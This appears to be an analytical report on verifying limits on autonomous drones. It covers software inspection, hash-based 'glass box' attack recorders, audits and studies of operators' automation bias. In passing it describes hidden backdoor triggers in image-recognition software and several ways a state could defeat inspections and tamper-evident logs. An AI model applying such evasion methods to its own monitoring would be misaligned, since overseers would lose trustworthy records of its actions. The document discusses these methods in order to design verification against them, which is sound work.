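### The same drone with different software

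Some limits on weapons are easy to check from the hardware. Gubrud and Altmann point out that inspectors could verify a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles, because most have no room for a crew. A munition without a camera or other sensor can't find a truck by itself. But once a drone has a sensor, a capable processor and a radio link, its hardware may be the same whether a person or the software decides to attack.

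A small drone might outline vehicles on its operator's screen and wait for an order to attack one. With another version of the software, it could attack without an order when the software calculates at least a 90 per cent probability that the vehicle is a tank. The two versions could differ by a few lines of code. An inspector might examine the drone in the morning and find only the first version, and a technician could load the second that afternoon.

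Reading the software wouldn't fully solve this, even if the state allowed it. The inspector would have to confirm that the drone's program was built from the code they had read, and look for a mode that appeared only after a rare signal. Image-recognition software is even harder to check, because its behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers, and an engineer can train it to respond to a hidden pattern that testers never show it. Gubrud and Altmann called it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous option, and expected governments to regard the attempt as far too intrusive.

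The change might be outside the drone. CSIS argues that the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones should count as part of an autonomous weapon. A drone that accepts orders by radio works the same way whether a person or a program sends them. Inspectors who examined only the drone would miss the change, so they would also need to see the control station and the software that feeds it.

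Many of the parts needed for autonomous weapons are already in ordinary use. According to CSIS, drones in Ukraine routinely have automatic target recognition and help with navigation, but nobody has yet fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish. CSIS considers Russia's V2U the closest so far. Making many remotely controlled weapons autonomous is therefore increasingly a matter of software.

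Random inspections could still catch a state that had already made the change. Suppose a state declares that every munition in a large fleet needs an operator's approval, but 5 per cent carry a prohibited version that doesn't. Each munition an inspector picks has a 95 per cent chance of being clean. The chance that a random sample of 30 contains at least one prohibited version is:

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

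If 5 per cent of a large fleet carries a prohibited version of the software, an inspector who checks 30 weapons at random has about a 79 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. Checking 59 raises the chance to 95 per cent. If only 1 per cent of the fleet carries the prohibited version, the chance with a sample of 30 is only 26 per cent. These figures assume that the inspector always recognizes the prohibited version. If the inspector misses hidden code half the time, the chance of detection in the first example drops from 79 to 53 per cent.

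Even a perfect inspection result is valid only for that day. A chemical weapons challenge inspection gives twelve hours' notice, which leaves little time to clean a factory but may be plenty for a unit to reload the approved software. The unit could then restore the prohibited version after the inspectors left.

### Whether a secret programme would stay secret

Gubrud and Altmann's argument that large programmes are hard to hide still holds for the most ambitious weapons. A swarm that could attack warships would need engineers, test ranges, targets, many flights and a lot of money. CSIS puts the 2027 budget request for the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group at roughly $54 billion, up from $225 million when the group began in late 2025. A government with a less open budget could hide the spending, but probably not all the activity it paid for.

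The argument is much weaker for an existing drone that needs only a small change, which an army could test at a closed site. Foreign intelligence might notice drones attacking without a radio link, but that wouldn't prove they were autonomous, because both sides in Ukraine also steer drones through fibre-optic cables, which give off no radio signal. An army could also test the drone in combat. CSIS describes Russia as learning from every engagement in Ukraine, and an observer there can't easily tell a test from an ordinary attack.

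The difficulty of hiding large tests would help an inspector much more under a ban on fully autonomous weapons than under an instrument that followed the September text. Gubrud and Altmann were writing about a ban, under which evidence of large autonomous trials would be evidence of a violation. The September text allows such weapons within limits. If a state is free to test autonomous munitions, a satellite image of the test doesn't show whether their software keeps to the permitted area and targets.

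### What governments say they will not show

Turkey raised the clearest objection, stating that it accepts no duty to share source code, training data or other proprietary technology. According to the United Nations transcript, it also wanted to protect legitimate research and industrial activity, and opposed using the group's work as the basis for a legally binding instrument. Turkey therefore objects to new obligations in general as well as to intrusive inspections. Turkish companies export armed drones widely, so they have commercial reasons to keep their software private.

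Other governments' known objections are less specific to software. In the biological weapons talks, for example, the United States was concerned about protecting commercial and defence secrets. Russia demands that each state choose its own methods of human control, but that demand isn't an explicit refusal to admit inspectors.

American policy also creates practical obstacles to inspection. The directive requires appropriate protection against tampering, which makes sense for a weapon that an enemy might capture but would also hinder a foreign inspector trying to read its memory. But the directive also asks for technology and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit, so the Pentagon should already have much of the material an inspector would need. It would have to decide to show some of it to foreigners, as it already does for arms sales through a formal disclosure process.

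Private suppliers know more about the software than most outsiders, and one of them has tried to limit its use. Liang reports that in early 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded with coercive measures against the company. The White House's June memorandum then directed agencies to ensure that no company or adversary could disable an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A rival would want similar assurance that the software in American weapons had not been secretly changed. The memorandum also makes suppliers unlikely to act as an outside check.

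### Checking without seeing everything

Four main technical proposals are meant to give inspectors enough evidence while protecting other information about the weapon: managed access, software hashes, tests before foreign observers and trusted hardware. Engineers and inspectors have used versions of all four in other fields, but there is no known public demonstration on an autonomous weapon to check compliance with a treaty.

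Managed access, a procedure in the chemical weapons treaty, might let inspectors read selected code in a closed room, on the host's computer, without taking a copy. Britain has tried something similar with telephone equipment. From 2010, specialists at a centre in Banbury funded by the Chinese company Huawei examined the company's source code. In 2018 the centre's oversight board reported that it could not be confident that this was exactly the code running in British networks. A rival army would have much less reason to cooperate than Huawei, which had a strong commercial interest in doing so. Inspectors can therefore be given access to source code, but reading it does not by itself show what software is in the weapon.

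Nuclear specialists have tried to avoid showing sensitive data. British and Norwegian teams built a radiation detector that displayed only a red or green light, and practised with it on mock warheads. An equivalent for an autonomous weapon might run agreed tests on its software and display only the results. It would be harder to design than the detector, which had to recognize a known radioactive source, because the software tests would have to cover many possible scenes.

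Hashes address the problem Britain had with Huawei. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. Inspectors could record the hash of an approved program and later compare it with the hash of the program in another munition, without reading either program. Gubrud and Altmann proposed hashes for sealing records of attacks, but the method works on any file. Matching hashes show only that the two programs are the same, so both could contain the same prohibited mode. Inspectors also need an independent way to read the memory, because a munition's software could be written to report the expected hash. Crews legitimately change some files before every mission, such as the search area and target list, so those files would need separate checks.

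Tests run in front of observers can show what the matching program does. The Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency last updated in 2011, is a partial precedent. It requires a state that deploys a new type of major weapon in the region to demonstrate that weapon to the other participants, usually within a year. But the host runs the demonstration, and the visitors do not get to choose difficult conditions for it.

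Combining hashes with observed tests would give inspectors considerably more than either method alone:

1. Inspectors choose a munition at random from an operational unit.
2. Technicians from both sides read its memory on agreed equipment and compute the hash, while the state keeps the program.
3. The same munition goes through trials in scenes that the observers choose from an agreed range, including some with the operator's link cut.
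4. Inspectors check that other munitions, also chosen at random, have the same hash.

This procedure would not require source code or training data, so it would respect the limit in Turkey's statement. It could show that the sampled weapons had the same program as one that had passed the trials, but it could miss a rare hidden mode, extra memory the technicians had not found, or software at the control station. Governments that object to any binding check would presumably still refuse it.

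Trusted hardware is meant to detect or prevent software changes made after inspectors leave. Phones and computers already contain chips that refuse to start unapproved software or keep a protected record of what has started. A similar chip in a munition could record the hash of each new program, which inspectors would read at their next visit. A stricter chip could stop unapproved software from running, but that would give outsiders some power to disable the weapon. The June memorandum rules out giving adversaries or companies that power over AI systems on which American forces depend. Few armies would accept it during a war, so a chip that only keeps records is more realistic.

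Both the host and the inspectors would have to trust the chip. The host would worry that a foreign chip could leak its secrets, and the inspectors would worry that the host's own chip could report false data. Gubrud and Altmann proposed a "glass box", a recorder with openly published hardware and software that inspectors would check periodically. They wanted these boxes on operators' consoles and possibly on the weapons too. The boxes would preserve evidence that a person had ordered each attack, but Gubrud and Altmann did not expect them to prove that a munition lacked an autonomous mode.

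## Recording who ordered each attack

If inspectors can't establish beforehand that a drone is unable to attack by itself, they can still ask afterwards whether a person ordered a particular attack. Gubrud and Altmann proposed a scheme for checking this in a 2013 working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of scientists and scholars concerned about military robots. The army keeps its own records of each attack, and the inspectors hold only short codes computed from them. When the army later hands over a record, the inspectors can use the code to tell whether it is the original.

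### How the boxes would work

For each attack by a remotely operated weapon, the operator's console would save the video and other data on the screen, a second video showing the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands given. It would also save codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. Each would carry their code on a physical key, and the weapon would not work without the keys.

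The army would keep the full record of each order to attack. A glass box on the console would store only a hash of that record and the time of the order, which Gubrud and Altmann call a "use of force identifier". A second glass box, on the weapon, would detect when a missile is launched or a gun is fired, and log the time and a hash of the weapon's own data. The console would send the identifier to the weapon's box by radio.

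In an invented attack by a drone carrying one missile, the boxes might produce this sequence:

| Time | Event | Stored data |
|---|---|---|
| 10:14:05 | The drone's software outlines three trucks on the screen | Video, in the army's record |
| 10:14:31 | The operator selects the second truck | Command, in the army's record |
| 10:14:52.3 | The operator orders the attack | Hash of the record and time of the order, in the console's box |
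| 10:14:53.1 | The missile leaves the drone | Time of launch and hash of the drone's data, in the weapon's box |
| 10:14:53.6 | The identifier arrives from the console | Copy of the identifier, in the weapon's box |

Three weeks later, inspectors from the treaty organization visit the base, check that both boxes are intact and download the hashes. The following spring, somebody alleges that the drone attacked by itself. The organization asks for the record of the order at 10:14:52, and the army hands it over. The inspectors compute the hash again. If it matches the one they downloaded, they have the original record. If an officer has cut out four seconds in which a bus drove past the truck, the hash won't match. The inspectors can't tell from the mismatch what the officer removed, but they know they can't rely on the file.

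Altmann returned to the scheme in 2024 and argued that watching attacks as they happen would be too intrusive and could give an enemy useful information. The organization would therefore wait until the data no longer mattered to the fighting, which might take months but probably not much more than a year. It could pick attacks at random or ask about ones that had raised doubts.

One weakness of the design is that the identifier reaches the drone after the launch. The drone can therefore fire without it, and inspectors have to compare two clocks to confirm that the order came first. Sending the identifier before the launch would be stronger. If the weapon's box numbered its entries and stored the identifier as entry 41 and the launch as entry 42, the sequence would be clear even if both clocks were wrong. The 2013 record ends with the order to attack, so the console could compute the hash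 before the launch. In Altmann's later version, the record continues until shortly after the order, so the console would have to hash the earlier part separately.

### What a matching record proves

A matching hash proves that nobody has altered the record since the box stored the code. If the clocks are accurate enough, the two times prove that the order came before the firing. The copy in the weapon's box shows that this weapon was in contact with this console around the time of the attack.

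None of this shows that the order caused the firing. If a drone in autonomous mode happened to launch its missile a second after the operator pressed the button, the codes would look the same. Inspectors would have to compare the target the operator selected with the one in the drone's data, which is a good reason to have records from both the operator and the drone.

A hash also can't show that the record was accurate when the console saved it. Software could order the attack and save a staged video with the order. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. A key identifies its owner, who may have lent it to a colleague or left it in the console for the whole shift. The video of the operator's hands makes it harder to fake an operator, but it is poor evidence of who the operator was.

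The codes also don't show that every weapon had a box. The scheme would require states to register all their remotely operated weapons, but an unregistered drone would leave no gap in the logs to reveal it. Even a perfect record that the right person gave the order doesn't show that the person judged well.

Gubrud and Altmann wanted states to be able to disclose selected details of an attack, but inspectors can check a record against its hash only if they have the whole file. The usual solution is to hash each part of the record separately and then compute a single hash from all those hashes. The army could then hand over the image of the truck and the order to attack, give only hashes for everything else, and still let inspectors confirm that both parts belong to the original record.

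### An audit of 200 firings

Suppose inspectors download the data from the boxes on a fleet of drones and find records of 200 firings. For 197 of them, an identifier in the weapon's box matches one in a console's box, with an order time earlier than the firing. The other three have no such match.

The inspectors can conclude that 197 firings followed a logged order and that the army has to explain the other three. They haven't yet seen what is in the records, so they can't conclude that a person controlled 98.5 per cent of the attacks. They also can't call the three firings autonomous, since those could have failed to match an order for other reasons.

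For the first unmatched firing, a console's box recorded an order two seconds earlier, but the weapon's box has no copy of the identifier. The most likely explanation is that the radio link failed just after the order. Inspectors should ask for the link data from both ends, and for the army's two records of the attack, to check whether the drone fired at the operator's target.

In the second case, the weapon's box has the identifier, but the order is timestamped 0.4 seconds after the firing. One of the clocks may have been wrong, or a program may have created the order automatically once the weapon had fired. Inspectors should ask when technicians last set each clock and check whether other firings by the same drone show a similar error.

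The third is the most serious, because no console's box contains an order within an hour of the firing. The army might say that shelling destroyed the console and its box. Inspectors should then ask for the damage report, the duty roster, the drone's data, and the drone itself so they can check its software. If the console is intact and its box was working that day, the missing order is much harder to explain.

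Inspectors should also check the 197 matching firings. An army could program a console to store a hash of meaningless data whenever a drone attacked autonomously, and all those firings would match. Inspectors would discover the fraud only when they asked for the original file, because the army would have none that both showed a person giving the order and produced the stored hash. If 10 of the 197 were fakes, opening 20 records at random would have about a 67 per cent chance of exposing at least one. Opening 40 would raise that to about 90 per cent. The army would have to prepare its fakes without knowing which records inspectors would request. A staged video made at the time of the attack could still pass.

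Finally, the inspectors should count the missiles. If the unit received 230 and has 20 left, 210 are gone, ten more than the boxes recorded. Some of the ten may have been lost in drone crashes, but others may have been fired by drones without boxes.

### Broken links, wrong clocks and missing boxes

To prove that the order came before the launch, the measured gap between them has to be larger than the two clocks' possible errors added together. In the invented attack, the order was recorded 0.8 seconds before the launch. If each clock could be wrong by half a second, the true gap could be anywhere from minus 0.2 to 1.8 seconds, so the drone might have fired first. If each clock were accurate to a tenth of a second, the true gap would be between 0.6 and 1.0 seconds, and the order would certainly have come first.

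Navigation satellites can easily provide that accuracy, but armies jam their signals. A quartz clock that runs fast by 20 parts in a million is about 1.7 seconds wrong after a day without correction. The boxes could compare their clocks before take-off and again after landing, which would let inspectors estimate the drift in between. If a drone never came back, inspectors would have only the first comparison.

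Whether an attack made without a communications link suggests a breach depends on the rule. If a person must order each attack, a drone that loses contact before the order should not fire, so firing during a long loss of contact is strong evidence of a breach. If the link fails after the order, the weapon's recorder can keep its data until the drone lands. If the rule lets the weapon choose targets within limits set beforehand, it may also let the weapon keep attacking without a link, and firing while out of contact would then not be evidence of a breach.

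Loitering munitions are the hardest case because the box on the weapon is destroyed in the attack. Altmann suggests that the weapon send its data to the control station just before it attacks, and that the station compute and store both hashes. Inspectors could still check the record, but all of it would have passed through the control station, and the weapon's part would be missing if jamming cut the link in the last seconds. Altmann lists rules for these weapons among the work still to do. This is a large gap in the scheme because many of the drones now in use are expendable.

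Negotiators would therefore have to decide how much missing data to tolerate. If they accepted a loss of 1.5 per cent, the proportion in the audit, an army that made 10,000 attacks a month could leave 150 of them unexplained and still comply. If they accepted none, honest armies would break the rule whenever the enemy jammed their radios. A reasonable compromise would be to tolerate scattered gaps but require an explanation for clusters. Jamming should affect all the units in an area, so inspectors would have reason to be suspicious if the gaps came mostly from one unit or one software version.

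Evidence from outside the army's records can help inspectors decide which gaps to pursue. Altmann mentions reactions that seem too fast for a person, and swarms that split into more independent groups than the available operators could have steered. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, adds evidence from drones that crash or are shot down, which may still contain flight logs and video. A drone with no means of receiving commands very probably acted on its own. But Kallenborn notes that a large group of drones may only be following pre-programmed routes, and that encryption or a self-destruct charge can leave investigators with little readable data.

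### Who vouches for the box

A government that wanted to cheat would own the console, the weapon and the base where both boxes are nearly always kept. Computer scientists have a similar problem with AI agents, whose activity logs usually come from the same software that runs the agents. *Hearsay* (2026), which assesses such logs, counts a record as tamper-evident only if an outsider can check it against something the software didn't write, such as a log kept by a second system. A record signed only by the software doesn't qualify.

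By that standard, two glass boxes that the army can reprogram count as one source of evidence. They are more convincing if inspectors can compare each box with its published design, and if the codes quickly leave the army's control. With inspections every six months, the army could have nearly half a year to replace the contents of a box. Altmann's 2024 version reduces this risk by allowing consoles to send their codes to a national server, from which the treaty organization could download them over a secure channel.

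However, frequent downloads could reveal an army's pattern of attacks if someone stole the organization's database. Gubrud and Altmann argued that a thief would learn nothing useful because the hashes look like gibberish. They are right about the hashes, but each one comes with a time, so a stolen database could show how many attacks an army made and when. It could also show where the attacks came from if the thief knew the location of each console. An army could avoid this by combining all of a day's codes into one hash and sending only that. It could send the individual codes months later, and inspectors could check that none had changed.

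An army might also delete an entire record along with its hash. Engineers can make this detectable by linking the entries in a log, so that removing one causes the check to fail on those that follow. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) describes such a log for a computer that an intruder controls completely, perhaps with physical access. If the intruder removes, shortens or alters the log, verification fails. But the design keeps data for the check on another machine, and it assumes that the intruder can't extract the secret keys from a protected chip without breaking the chip. A state with its own weapons laboratories might be able to extract them. Inspectors could respond by replacing boxes at random and taking the old ones apart.

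It also matters whether a weapon may fire before its box has safely stored the record. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) addresses the civilian version of this question with RuntimeGuard-AI V2, a program that records an AI system's decisions, the policy behind each one and whether the record is in durable storage. The paper calls the program a local evidence mechanism because it has no outside witness. If a weapon had to wait for its box, no firing would go unrecorded, but a broken box would disable the weapon, which few armies would accept. A more acceptable rule would let the weapon fire anyway and have a separate counter number each shot, so that a lost record would at least leave a gap in the numbers.

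Rival states would also have to agree on how to compute the hashes. Russia might not trust the American standard, SHA-256, and the United States might not trust the Russian one. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) mentions an existing solution, which is to use both. A forger would then have to defeat both, so each government would need to trust only its own standard.

These logging systems come from outside the field of autonomous weapons, and the glass boxes are much less developed. Altmann's 2024 article contains a design and a list of proposed tests, but no trial results. Altmann proposes starting with simulations, systematically studying ways to cheat, and then testing hardware with the cooperation of governments, as Britain and Norway did for nuclear warheads. Until somebody does this work, Altmann's judgement that the scheme can check compliance with adequate certainty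 rests on reasoning alone.

Altmann expects few technical or financial obstacles, because armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks and the extra cost would be negligible compared with developing and maintaining the weapons. The cost argument is convincing for a large drone that flies hundreds of missions, but less so for a cheap one that flies once, because even a simple box would add noticeably to its price. Altmann sees political will as the main problem. Russia, for example, demands that each state choose its own methods of control, which conflicts with putting a standard box on every console. Altmann also suggests that states could begin without a treaty by giving their hashes to an intermediary they trust, which could later confirm that a recording was authentic.

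### If a person sets only the limits

The glass boxes check compliance with a stricter rule than the one delegates agreed in September 2026. Gubrud and Altmann wanted a convention requiring a person to decide on every use of force. The commander would need enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment, and would otherwise have to hold fire. The only exceptions would be a few supervised defences against threats too fast for people to respond to, such as incoming missiles, and those defences would need records too.

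The September text, by contrast, lets a weapon choose its own targets within limits. If inspectors used the 2013 scheme unchanged, every attack on a target the weapon had chosen would look like a firing without an order, even if the attack complied with the text.

The third unmatched firing in the audit had no order within an hour, which is close to proof of a breach under the 2013 rule. Under the September text, the firing might be acceptable if an officer had authorized a search of that area before launch and the drone had kept to the limits. Inspectors would therefore have to match each firing to a mission. In the invented mission with eight munitions, one authorization before 14:00 would have to cover up to six attacks.

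For that, the army would have to record more than a single order:

| Data to record | When to store the hash | What inspectors could check |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted target types, with the target profile and software version | Before launch | Whether the software put every target in a permitted class |
| Boundaries of the area | Before launch | Whether every attack was inside them |
| Start and end of the search | Before launch | Whether any attack came too early or too late |
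| Maximum number of engagements for the whole group | Before launch | Whether the total stayed within it |
| Who authorized the mission, and what they knew about civilians in the area | Before launch | Who accepted the limits, and on what information |
| Every change to the settings and its source | At each change | Whether a person made it |
| Time, position, sensor image and target class for each attack | At each attack | Whether the attack kept to the limits |
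| Link failures, abort commands and the fate of each munition | During and after the mission | Whether there is an explanation for missing data |

The most important step is storing the first hash before launch, because otherwise an army could set its limits afterwards and draw the area around the places its munitions had hit. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes that people write "advance control directives" before they deploy an autonomous system, so that somebody is morally and legally responsible for what follows. If the directive contained the limits in the table, it would be the natural document to hash.

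Nobody can reconstruct a video from its hash, but an enemy could work out a short list of settings by hashing every possibility and seeing which one matched. If the army chooses from 200,000 possible positions for the search area, 96 starting times, 10 durations and 10 maximum numbers of attacks, there are 1.92 billion combinations. An enemy who knew those options and had the hash could test them all within minutes on an ordinary computer. The army can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before computing the hash and keeping that number secret until it hands over the record.

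The boxes might also have to go in different places. In a network whose parts swap roles, like the one described in EJIL: Talk!, boxes on the console and the munition could both fail to record the computer that chose the target. Each attack record would need to identify that computer and the machines that supplied the data, and all of them would need their own logs.

One advantage of numerical limits is that an army may be able to prove it kept to them without revealing them. The warhead proposal would apply zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical method of showing that hidden data obey a rule, to records of nuclear warheads. An army could in principle use the same method to prove that all six recorded positions were inside the authorized area without disclosing the positions or the area. The proof would be only as reliable as the recorded positions, and it could not verify the officer's reasons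 for thinking the area safe to search.

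## Judging whether the person who approved an attack was in control

Even a complete and accurate log may show only that somebody pressed a button. In the hypothetical attack on the truck, 47 seconds passed between the software outlining shapes and the operator giving the order. The operator might have spent that time studying the truck and the road around it, or chatting to a colleague before picking one of the shapes. The logged times and hashes would be the same in both cases. To distinguish them, an assessor has to find out what the operator could see, what they could refuse, and how they behave when the software is wrong.

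### What an assessor would examine

| What to examine | Evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Information shown | Saved screen; which files the operator opened | The screen may show a score without the reasons for it |
| Time available | Time from recommendation to decision, and to the deadline | A quick approval may follow days of work by other people |
| Power to refuse | Orders; interviews; what happened after earlier refusals | A written right to refuse means little if commanders punish those who use it |
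| Training | Course records; scores in exercises | A course may teach the controls but not the software's usual mistakes |
| Workload | Decisions per shift; rosters; other duties | A daily average hides the hour in which 40 recommendations arrived |
| Rejection rate | Approvals and refusals in the log | The right rate depends on how often the recommendations are wrong |

It is often easier to show that an officer could not have judged an attack properly than to show that the officer did. Suppose a recommendation comes with four intelligence reports that take ten minutes to read. An officer who approves the recommendation after 20 seconds without opening any of the reports has not weighed them. If the officer had opened all four and taken 15 minutes, the log would be consistent with careful judgement but would not prove it.

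Even a well-trained person can make mistakes under a heavy workload. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, a 2025 paper on drones that fly alongside crewed fighters, describes a pilot who receives a rapid list of targets during a fight and misses that one is a civilian aircraft.

The rejection rate is the easiest of these measures to compute and to misread. Suppose two officers each reject one of 100 recommendations, so both have a rejection rate of 1 per cent. The first officer's software made one error, and the officer rejected it. The second officer's software made ten errors, so the officer approved at least nine of them.

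A high rejection rate can also be a bad sign, because people sometimes reject good information. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after disregarding correct information from the ship's combat system. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses this example to show that distrusting a system can also get people killed. If an instrument set a minimum rejection rate, units could meet it by rejecting targets they lacked the aircraft to attack.

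### Experiments on wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used features such as the shape of the tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and a limit of 7 or 10 seconds per round. In most of these rounds, after participants answered, an AI system or a human analyst recommended an answer that was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change theirs.

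Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent in the middle of the scale and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while people who know more learn when to question it.

However, that measure counts every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than tossing a coin, so many had good reason to take advice. The evidence for the top of the scale also comes from few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly.

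The 2026 study deals with the first problem by analysing right and wrong advice separately. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the original participants who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They focused on the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against a guide. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and views on AI.

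This is encouraging for armies that rely on training, but it doesn't show that training caused the difference. The two groups took part three years apart, and people who get into West Point may differ from other students in ways the adjustment missed. The cadets' result also rests on only 20 cases in which a cadet followed wrong advice, and the cadets were not under fire.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45 per cent of all the trials analysed. That figure is probably too high. The number of cadet trials, 516, is about what one would expect if the analysis included every easier round with AI advice, even when the cadet had already given the recommended answer. Keeping a correct answer would then count as rejecting correct advice. The same problem would make the 8.3 per cent figure too low, because some cadets would already have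 given the wrong answer the AI recommended.

People did much worse when they had nothing to check the advice against. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission with 135 participants. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight pictures, each marked as enemy or civilian, for about two-thirds of a second apiece. They then saw one of the pictures again without its mark and had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent.

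Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to model real targeting. Their percentage also isn't directly comparable with the West Point one, because some of the reversals corrected a mistake. Still, the gap between the two experiments suggests that an assessor should look first at what information the operator was shown. An operator who sees only a score has to trust it or guess, and being able to zoom in on the truck would give them a way to resist bad advice.

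Advice from people can have the same effect. In Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues' *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), 62 US military cadets spent three months in command exercises with either a robot or a human adviser. They then answered a written dilemma that traded soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 30 cadets changed their answer, in almost equal proportions for the robot and the human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

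The study had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers anyway. But proportionality requires similar judgements, and these cadets' answers depended a good deal on the latest advice. An assessor should therefore ask who briefed the officer, and in what order, even if no software was involved.

### What officers said about Lavender

Experiments test individuals, but in a war an officer also has orders, quotas and a commander waiting for an answer. The best-known dispute over wartime approvals concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza to find members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Abraham's *‘Lavender’*, an investigation that +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024, relies on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war.

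According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak marked 37,000 people as potential targets. One officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, only to confirm that the target was a man. An officer in the same investigation, quoted by Common Dreams, described handling dozens of targets a day. Sixty targets at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes, so the number of targets can't explain the haste unless the officer also had a great deal of other work.

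The error rate in the report comes from a check about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff reviewed several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. If 10 per cent of the 37,000 people marked were errors, 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. But the early sample is a poor guide to later accuracy, because the officers also said that the army lowered the required score on days when it ran short of targets. A looser definition of a Hamas operative then brought in police officers and civil defence workers. Checking that a target was male would have caught very few of these mistakes.

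The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied the central claims in a statement, which the Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. In the version on its own website, the IDF also says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

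These accounts contradict each other about what the software did, but their descriptions of the approvals could both be true, because the army described what its directives required and the officers described what they actually did. An assessor would need the directives, but couldn't treat them as evidence that anyone followed them.

A Washington Post investigation in December 2024, based on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, supports parts of both accounts. Its sources also said that Lavender scored people. They said checking a recommendation from Lavender or a related system took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Two of them said that at the start of the war the army reduced the number of pieces of human intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. A soldier said that in some cases poorly trained troops attacked people without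 corroborating the prediction. Reports to senior commanders didn't indicate whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm. The army told the newspaper that these tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians, and an intelligence official said an officer had to sign off on every recommendation.

Kahn and colleagues cite the Post's reporting to argue that the claim of 20 seconds per target was likely incorrect, which goes a little too far. The Post's range makes it doubtful that 20 seconds describes the whole system, but some officers may have worked that fast in some weeks, and a few attacks apparently went ahead with no check. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence institute RUSI, takes the safer position that outsiders can't fully assess the claims unless the army opens its systems to them. With that access, an assessor could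 largely settle how long reviews took by comparing when analysts opened each file with when they approved the attack.

The officers also said they had to treat Lavender's selections essentially as orders. If so, automation bias is the wrong explanation for much of what happened. An officer who spotted every error in a laboratory test might still have approved the strikes, because commanders had already decided to accept the software's mistakes. Kahn and colleagues also distinguish an operator's bias from procedures that require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. An assessor who tested only the operators would miss the commanders' responsibility.

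### A test with planted errors

To measure how well an operator catches errors, an assessor has to know which recommendations are wrong. In real operations nobody may ever find out. In an exercise, testers can plant the errors themselves. Suppose they give an operator 100 invented recommendations, of which 10 are wrong, and get this result:

| | Rejected | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 4 | 6 | 10 |
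| Correct recommendations | 8 | 82 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The operator caught 4 of the 10 errors and approved the other 6 wrong targets. Two-thirds of the operator's rejections were mistakes. Someone who saw only the rejection rate would have thought the operator was careful, because 12 per cent is close to the true share of errors. The check reduced errors from 10 per cent of the recommendations to 6.8 per cent of the approvals, so it removed less of the danger than a commander might assume.

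The operator wasn't guessing, though. Someone who rejected 12 recommendations at random would catch 1.2 errors on average, and would have less than a 2 per cent chance of catching four or more.

Ten errors are too few to estimate precisely how often an operator catches them. An operator who catches four of the ten could plausibly have a long-run rate anywhere between about 12 and 74 per cent, and another who catches eight might be no better. With 40 catches out of 100 errors, the range would narrow to about 30 to 50 per cent. But if only one recommendation in ten is wrong, presenting 100 errors takes 1,000 recommendations, which is more than 80 hours of work at five minutes each.

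Testers could shorten the exercise by planting errors more often, but the operator would soon become suspicious. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias mistakes with software that is always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. An operator who catches 40 per cent of errors when one recommendation in ten is wrong might therefore catch far fewer when one in a thousand is wrong. Pooling the results of 20 operators would give 200 errors and a useful average for the unit, but it could hide an operator who caught none.

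The types of error matter as much as the number. Ten tanks in the wrong place are easier to spot than one ambulance that looks like a troop carrier, and missing the ambulance is worse. Outside observers should therefore choose the errors in secret, as in weapon trials, from a list based on mistakes the software has made. Because the recommendations are invented, the army could let foreigners watch without showing them real intelligence.

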